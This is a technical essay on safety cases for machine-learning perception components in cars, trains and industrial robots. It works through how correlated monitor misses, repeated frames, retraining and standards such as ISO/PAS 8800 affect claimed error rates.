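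A safety case combines mitigations by linking assumptions to guarantees. For example, the camera team guarantees sharp images. The network team assumes sharp images and guarantees that the network finds 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres. The planning team relies on that 99%. If mud on the lens blurs the images, the network team's guarantee no longer applies, even if the network's test was flawless.

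Doubts about separate claims add up. Suppose the conclusion depends on three claims all being true, and an assessor puts their chances of being false at 10%, 10% and 5%. The chance that at least one is false is between 10% and 25%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. It is about 23% if they are independent.

Doubt also raises the expected error rate. If an assessor is 90% sure that the network misses 1% of pedestrians, but sees a 10% chance that it misses 5% because the test included few children, the expected miss rate is

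$$0.9\times1\%+0.1\times5\%=1.4\%.$$

A safety case that reports only the 1% leaves this out. The August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as ISO/PAS 8800, includes a way to show such doubts. Developers can add an argument, called an assurance claim point, for why others should trust a particular assumption, piece of evidence or step of reasoning.

### One concern on a driverless train

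Schnitzer and colleagues show in detail how to turn a broad concern into a testable requirement. Their example is a network that marks the track in a driverless train's camera images. They split one concern, lack of robustness, into three goals: arguing that deliberate attacks are irrelevant, achieving good performance in each adverse condition in the ODD, and searching for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

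For the adverse conditions, they list sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden tracks and geometric changes to the image. Each condition $i$ gets its own test set $D_i$ and threshold $v_i$. The requirement is

$$\mathrm{PI}(D_i)\ge v_i\quad\text{for every }i,$$

where PI is a performance measure, such as the mean IoU of the predicted and the true track. The requirement is either true or false. If it is false, engineers apply a mitigation and measure again, until the network passes.

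Suppose the threshold for heavy rain is an average score of 0.85 and the network scores 0.81. The engineers add rainy images to the training data, and the retrained network scores 0.86. It now meets the requirement, but that average could come from 95 images that score 0.905 each and five in which the network finds no track.

Repeating the cycle until a network passes also raises the chance that a network that isn't good enough will pass by luck. If each such network has a 20% chance of passing and the engineers test five, the chance that at least one passes is 67%, assuming independent results. A final test on new images would guard against this.

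The requirement also depends on a different concern, whether synthetic images are realistic. Real images of every condition are scarce, so Schnitzer and colleagues simulate the conditions by altering real images. To show that the altered images are realistic, they require the network to perform about equally well on real and synthetic images and its internal activity to be similar on both. But checking synthetic rain this way takes some real images of rain, and a network that is equally bad on both would meet the performance requirement.

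Schnitzer and colleagues leave the threshold values to a team of experts in AI, safety and railways, who should consider how likely and how severe each condition is. They warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence when its effect on the whole system is unclear. They do not claim that the evidence in their example is sufficient, and their method does not estimate the probability of harm. Its strength is that an assessor can see exactly which requirement a network has met and can challenge the threshold.

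### Assigning a mitigation to a risk

The risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues stops much earlier. They combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, and apply both to five limitations of neural networks. For an unfamiliar object that makes the network fail, they rate the impact as high and the feasibility of an attack as medium, which gives a high risk. They recommend data augmentation and OOD detection for this risk, explainability methods and logging for misclassifications that are hard to trace, and plausibility checks for objects that make no sense in the scene.

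These assignments are not evidence that the mitigations work, because Pavlitska and colleagues neither test the mitigations nor rate the risks again with them in place. Their safety analysis ends with goals such as reliable detection in previously unseen scenarios, but gives no miss rate that a test could refute. The assessment can help a team decide what to work on first, but the team still has to show that the work reduced the risk.

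### Monitors that miss the same objects

Suppose a detector misses 1% of objects. Half of these misses are easy to catch, such as a clearly visible pedestrian missed because of an odd pose. The other half are hard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing in fog. Two monitors each catch 90% of the easy misses and 20% of the hard ones, or 55% of all misses.

A developer who knows only the averages might reason that each monitor lets through 45% of the misses, so that both let through

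$$1\%\times0.45\times0.45\approx0.20\%$$

of all objects. The true figure is higher, even if the monitors are independent within each group:

$$0.5\%\times0.1\times0.1+0.5\%\times0.8\times0.8=0.325\%.$$

The first monitor removes most of the easy misses, so 89% of those that remain are hard. The second monitor therefore catches only 28% of the remaining misses, not 55%. Adding more monitors of the same kind makes the estimate from multiplying their miss rates even less accurate.

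| Monitors | Objects missed, by multiplying averages | Objects actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.325% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.16% |

In general, if $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two monitors' chances of letting a particular miss through, the share that gets past both is

$$\overline{m_1m_2}=\overline{m_1}\,\overline{m_2}+\mathrm{Cov}(m_1,m_2),$$

where the bars denote averages over all misses. The covariance is positive when both monitors struggle with the same objects. In the example it is 0.1225, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.2025 and 0.325.

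The covariance can also be negative. If the second monitor used radar and caught 20% of the easy misses and 90% of the hard ones, its average would still be 55%, but only 0.08% of objects would get past both monitors. A developer therefore cannot choose the second monitor from the averages alone.

A *common-cause failure* is an extreme case of dependence, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, it may defeat the detector and every monitor that uses the same image. The federal investigation of Tesla's cameras describes crashes of this type. Shared training data, wrong labels or a power failure can also cause components that look separate on a diagram to fail together. If all safeguards of one kind fail to catch the same tenth of the misses, adding more of that kind cannot reduce total misses by more than 90%.

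The same kinds of monitor can complement each other in one test and overlap in another. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combines monitors for a camera-based system that helps aircraft land. In one test, the gain from combining different types of monitor was nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they must have caught mostly different errors. A monitor for the ODD and one for unfamiliar images together reduced the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127. On artificially degraded images, however, a monitor meant to predict wrong outputs added almost nothing to the one for unfamiliar images. A safety case therefore needs the combined result for each triggering condition.

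Repeated images raise the same problem as repeated monitors. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, describe a detector that should stop a robot arm when someone comes near. On a deliberately difficult test set, it missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or 25.18%. Their limit is $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, and they calculate that combining nine consecutive frames would meet it, since

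$$0.2518^9\approx4\times10^{-6}.$$

They state that this holds only if the frames are statistically independent and the detector has no systematic errors. But they found systematic errors in the same tests. The detector had trouble with people who were bending down to tie a shoe, partly hidden by a box or wearing unusual clothing. A worker may take several seconds to tie a shoe, so nine frames can all contain the same miss.

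The calculation also compares a probability for one run of nine frames with a limit per hour. At ten frames per second, an hour with someone always in view contains 4,000 separate runs. Even if misses were independent, the detector would miss the person in all nine frames of about 0.016 runs per hour. If each such run were a dangerous failure, the rate would be roughly 1,600 times the limit.

Adding a different kind of safeguard is more promising. Kurzidem and colleagues use three cameras at different angles and a conventional motion detector that doesn't need to recognise a person. These should help with hidden people and unusual poses, but both the network and the motion detector might miss a worker who kneels very still.

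### What the standards require

ISO 21448 provides a general argument framework and guidance on measures, testing and operation. The industry association ASAM summarises the standard in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* as requiring developers to prove that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. Developers must define their own acceptance criteria and justify them for the particular vehicle.

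ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to machine learning. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists many of its requirements. On the effectiveness of measures, developers must:

- define sufficient measures to meet the safety requirements and to reduce the risk from remaining errors
- support the effectiveness of the chosen combination of measures with an argument
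- give every test of an AI component pass/fail criteria
- confirm that the AI system meets its safety requirements once it is part of the larger vehicle system

A developer could argue that augmentation, a monitor and a second sensor are sufficient together without showing that the augmentation contributed anything. That argument may be enough to show that one car is safe, but it gives other developers no reason to adopt the augmentation.

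ISO/PAS 8800 also describes individual measures, including augmentation, calibration and heat maps, but only in an informative annex, so a developer can't cite a measure's inclusion as proof that it works. ISO explains in the document's introduction that AI applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would ensure a low risk. Each project needs its own argument, and developers must choose the metrics, thresholds and amount of testing themselves. ISO lists both standards as due for revision.

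Hawkins gives an example in which a network must detect stop signs in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. This requirement is derived from the car's braking distance and a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, though the example gives no figure for the latter. Other requirements limit false detections and errors in position. Hawkins then combines all three into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

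Each step can lose part of the safety goal. If 20 signs appear in equally many frames, a detector that finds 19 of them in every frame and never finds the twentieth also reaches 95%. The car would then drive past one stop sign in 20. The step to average precision has a similar problem. A detector that finds 90% of signs and makes no false detections has an average precision of 0.90, so it meets the network's requirement but fails the 95% requirement from which that requirement was derived. Hawkins notes that developers must justify that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

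The fog test has the same difficulty. The network is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The chosen model kept an average precision of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, but the test did not include human drivers. The haze was artificial, as was some of the fog in the training data, so the result needs support from tests on pictures of real fog.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), this translation does not yet exist for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a driver must take over on request. Without it, a developer can show that a network meets its threshold but not that the threshold is strict enough.

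### Retesting after a change

Further training of a network changes which errors its monitor faces, so earlier test results for the monitor may no longer apply. For this reason, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it an "illusory" solution to test a monitor once and then multiply the improved network's rate of dangerous errors by the share that the monitor missed in that test.

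In one simulation study, a neural network drove a car and a separate lidar monitor could brake. Versions of the network saved at several stages of training each drove the same scenarios without the monitor. The recorded drives were then replayed with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before each crash. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective. In some cases, the network alone became safer while the car with the monitor became less safe. The simulation was simple and the networks were far from road-ready, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it would in real cars.

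For example, suppose the earlier detector with two monitors is retrained, and this removes most of its easy misses but adds a few hard ones. All figures are shares of all objects.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Easy misses | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Hard misses | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| All misses by the detector | 1.00% | 0.70% |
| Misses that also get past both monitors | 0.325% | 0.385% |

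The detector misses 30% fewer objects, but the whole system misses 18% more. A developer who reused the monitors' old combined result would expect the system to miss 0.23% of objects instead of 0.385%.

Changing the ODD can have the same effect without any change to the software. If the car starts operating in a foggier region and hard misses double from 0.5% to 1%, the detector's total miss rate rises by half, from 1% to 1.5%, but the rate of misses that get past both monitors nearly doubles, to 0.645%.

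Changing one mitigation can also invalidate the evidence for another. If developers replace the first monitor, the second receives a different mix of errors. If they raise the first monitor's alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, they have to check whether the second catches the errors that the first now misses. A new camera can affect the network, its calibration and every monitor that uses the images.

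Vardal and colleagues (2024) include these dependencies in a process for handling change. After a change in the environment, developers assess its impact and, if necessary, retrain the network. They then repeat part of the original assurance process, create new monitors and update the safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 also has sections on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and on revalidating and reapproving a retrained system.

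When part of the system changes, developers can keep evidence that does not depend on the change. After retraining the network, for example, they can keep evidence about the car's braking distance and the accuracy of the existing labels. Retraining affects miss rates, confidence scores and the monitors' results, so developers should test these again, separately and together, in both easy and difficult conditions.

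To show with 95% confidence that the whole system misses fewer than one object in 10,000, a developer needs to test it on about 30,000 independent objects without a single miss. One who retrains the network every month would need a test of that size every month. Replaying recorded drives through the new version reduces the need to collect new data, but only as long as nobody uses those recordings to train or tune the system.
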